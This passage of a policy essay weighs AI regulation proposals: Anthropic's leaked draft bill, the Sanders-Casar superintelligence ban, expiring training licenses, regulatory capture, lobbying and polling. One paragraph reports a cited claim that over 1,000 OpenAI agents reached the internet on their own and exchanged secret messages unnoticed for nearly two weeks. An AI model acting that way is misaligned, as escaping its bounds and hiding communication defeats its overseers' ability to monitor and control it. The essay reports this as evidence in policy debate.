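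These reasons are respectable, but they also serve the company's interests, and Anthropic's draft bill showed how tightly they can lead it to limit the government's power to block a model. Under the draft, which Politico published on 16 October, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case before it could block a model. The risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and to involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*.

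Safety groups were furious about Anthropic's draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it had made him "viscerally angry". Critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued that a dangerous model would be much harder to block under the draft than under that bill, and that the draft set no standards for the outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. Developers could also pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

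Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause on overriding state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Amodei's outline six weeks later went further and dropped the condition that a risk be imminent. The criticism may have contributed to this change, though Amodei had other reasons to want stronger rules by then. The outline still leaves the burden of action on the government.

### The case for stopping first

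Sanders and Casar think slowing down is too weak a response. Sanders compares AI development to driving toward a cliff and says the driver should "hit the brakes" instead of easing off the gas (Stan 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). Casar complains that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck. The comparison fits default-off rules, because a food truck generally needs a permit to open and has to renew it.

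Supporters' main evidence is that companies have lost control of their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI that reached the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. A halt that begins only when somebody notices a danger would have come at least that late.

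The same statement quotes the companies' promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta later made similar commitments to halt. Sanders and Casar say that none of them has taken meaningful steps to honor these promises. That was a fair complaint about promises that let a company judge its own safeguards, but OpenAI had paused some training in August, before the statement appeared, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed work since. The record supports letting someone outside the company decide more strongly than it supports a pause for every developer above a threshold, including one whose safeguards have worked.

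Some of the companies' employees want tighter limits than their employers do. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. More than 1,300 employees across the US frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development (Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*). A signatory could still oppose both the Sanders-Casar pause and a license that lapses.

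Expiring licenses have few organized supporters, and none of the bills compared earlier includes them. People who want strict rules mostly ask for a ban or a pause, while those who want moderate rules mostly ask for testing and a power to block.

### The objections and how well they hold up

The oldest objection is that people lose the benefits of whatever the regulator holds back. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, has long argued that governments should allow AI development and deal with harms as they appear, because requiring proof of safety first delays better medicine and safer transport. Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance makes the same case in the Washington Examiner article *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), using the FDA's record. The agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than in 2024,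 although companies were testing many more drugs than before the pandemic.

A difference of four drugs in one year proves little, since approvals also depend on how many of the drugs work. Amodei gives a better reply by treating AI differently from the things people make with it. For drugs that AI helps discover, Amodei worries more about slow regulators than about missed risks, and wants the FDA to accept computer simulations in place of some animal and human tests. A country could speed up those approvals while slowing the training of new frontier models. The objection still has some force, because a stronger model might find a drug that today's models can't.

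Lyons doubts that drug-style approval suits AI and warns that a government certificate may give the public false confidence. He prefers to rely on lawsuits after harm occurs and on the companies' own caution, noting that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April without being ordered to. Sacks also relies on liability. In September he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but he objected to an approval process that replaces product liability and to an antitrust waiver that would let them "form a cartel" (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

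Approval can displace liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a heart catheter blocked an injured patient's claims under state law. A year later it let a patient sue over an FDA-approved drug, because Congress had written the drug law differently from the device law. An AI statute could preserve liability with one clause, which Amodei's outline already recommends. Liability is a poor substitute for approval when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, because the company could not pay for all of it.

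Voluntary restraint also binds only the company that chooses it, as with Anthropic's decision on Mythos. If each company fears that its rivals will continue, all of them may keep going even though all would prefer to slow down together. Amodei wants a legal mandate for this reason. The two obvious ways to solve this are an antitrust waiver and a binding law, and Sacks opposes both.

The Center for American Progress objects to the licensing system that it says the Trump administration already runs in practice, without authority from Congress and with standards that nobody outside government can read. Under such a system, a president could delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or let one party's campaign staff use a new model before an election. The think tank accepts that government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but wants Congress to define a temporary power to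 do so, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The restriction would expire, rather than the permission, so work could resume if officials did nothing.

Published standards and written reasons would address most of these complaints under either default. They would do less about deliberate delay, because a court can review a bad reason for refusing a license, but it is much harder to show that an office was slow on purpose.

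The worry about China applies to every long halt. Five months of idle chips would shrink the American lead by the same amount whether a judge ordered the halt or a license lapsed. But a license can lapse by accident, without anyone having weighed what a rival would do in the meantime. Sanders and Casar would reply that the danger is shared, and their bill would commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls. Amodei also wants safety talks with China, but would keep chips from it so that democracies stay ahead. Neither plan helps much if an American halt begins before China has agreed to anything and lasts longer than the American lead.

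### Would an expiry date weaken the largest companies?

Sacks calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because big developers can absorb its fixed costs and the makers of small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen contrast this with safety advocates' view that small models are risky too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. That view strengthens Sacks's point, because rules that covered small models would impose the costs on small developers. A high computing threshold would spare those developers, but it would also exempt the small models that worry safety advocates.

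Critics on the left share the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

Short license terms worsen one kind of regulatory capture, in which rules keep new competitors out. Suppose each license requires a safety case that costs $5 million, whatever the size of the company. A developer would pay that once for a permanent license, but about $20 million a year for a license that must be renewed every 90 days. That is 0.2% of computing spending for a developer that spends $10 billion a year on it, and 4% for a challenger that spends $500 million. The government could avoid this effect by paying for the reviews or charging fees in proportion to computing.

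An expiry date also exposes established companies to loss, which a rule designed for their benefit would normally avoid. New York's taxi medallions are an example of such a rule. The city limited their number, and owners could keep or sell them indefinitely, so by 2014 a medallion sold for more than $1 million. Owners had good reason to defend that system, but they would have liked it much less if every medallion had expired after 90 days unless an inspector approved the taxi again. A company that only wanted protection from competitors would ask for something like a medallion. Altman's 2023 proposal was closer to that than anything OpenAI or Anthropic proposed in late 2026, which is modest evidence against the most cynical reading of their recent statements.

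The other kind of capture is influence over the regulator's decisions. An expiry date gives the company more reason to seek it, because the company needs a favorable decision every term. In the earlier chip example, a 30-day halt wastes $144 million. If the company thinks each renewal has a 10% chance of failing and causing such a halt, removing that risk is worth up to $14.4 million per renewal, or about $58 million a year with four renewals. The company could spend that money on better safety evidence or on lobbyists and jobs for former officials, and the regulator controls which works better.

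Politicians may also learn to profit from expiration dates. Congress let the research tax credit expire and revived it many times between 1981 and 2015, when it made the credit permanent. The law professor Rebecca Kysar has argued that temporary tax breaks let legislators collect campaign contributions from the same companies repeatedly. A president with power over AI renewals could ask for other favors, such as changes to what a model writes about politics.

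An expiry date probably makes incumbents less secure without making the regulator more independent. It shifts power toward whoever signs the renewal. If that person answers to the president and decides in private, the companies will have strong reasons to please the president. Publishing each decision and having the regulator, rather than the companies, choose the auditors would reduce this danger, but neither would lower the cost for a new entrant.

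### Money and public opinion

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta spends more than $24 million a year. Lobbying disclosures list subjects and bills, so they rarely show whether a company lobbied against a halt or only against the default.

Campaign groups have raised much more. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, who has since co-written OpenAI's call for capability limits. Brockman's two positions are compatible, since someone can want limits but prefer one national standard to fifty state ones, but the fund has attacked candidates who favor strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates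 who support AI safeguards, and in June Amodei promised substantial money for Anthropic's legislative proposals. The largest donors on both sides therefore include some who would be subject to the rules.

Polls suggest that the public is more cautious than Congress. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. In that survey, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop it, or that nobody should until it was proven safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80% favored keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% favored faster development with fewer rules.

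The first survey comes closer to a default-off rule because it asked about proof before development. But its sponsor campaigns for such a rule, and the 64% includes both people who want a condition on development and people who want a permanent ban. Neither survey asked whether work should stop because an office was late, or whether people would accept losing a service they already used. Support for requiring proof could fall quickly after the rule first stops work without good reason.

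### What the midterm elections change

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which gives them the committee chairs. They can hold the hearings on secret approvals that the Center for American Progress has asked for, and demand the administration's unpublished standards. They can also hold votes on bills that Republican leaders had not acted on. Every bill pending in the current Congress expires when that Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs.

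Such a bill would be hard to pass. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Trump's executive order of June 2026 said that it did not authorize mandatory licensing for new models. In September neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the companies' calls for regulation (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)), and Sacks told CBS that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026)). The administration might also prefer to keep its informal power over releases, which such a statute would limit.

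A narrower law looks more likely. The FRONTIER Act already has a sponsor from each party, and Democrats could attach parts of it to a spending or defense bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Disclosure of government restrictions might attract Republicans who distrust the current arrangement, as well as companies that want to know what officials expect of them. Such a law would probably make it easier for the government to block a model but not require anyone to get permission first.

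An expiring license for training is unlikely to pass before the 2028 presidential election unless a serious accident changes the politics. Both major drug laws followed disasters. Frontier development is allowed by default until Congress acts, so supporters of a license need majorities in both chambers and the president's support, and opponents can block it with any one of the three.
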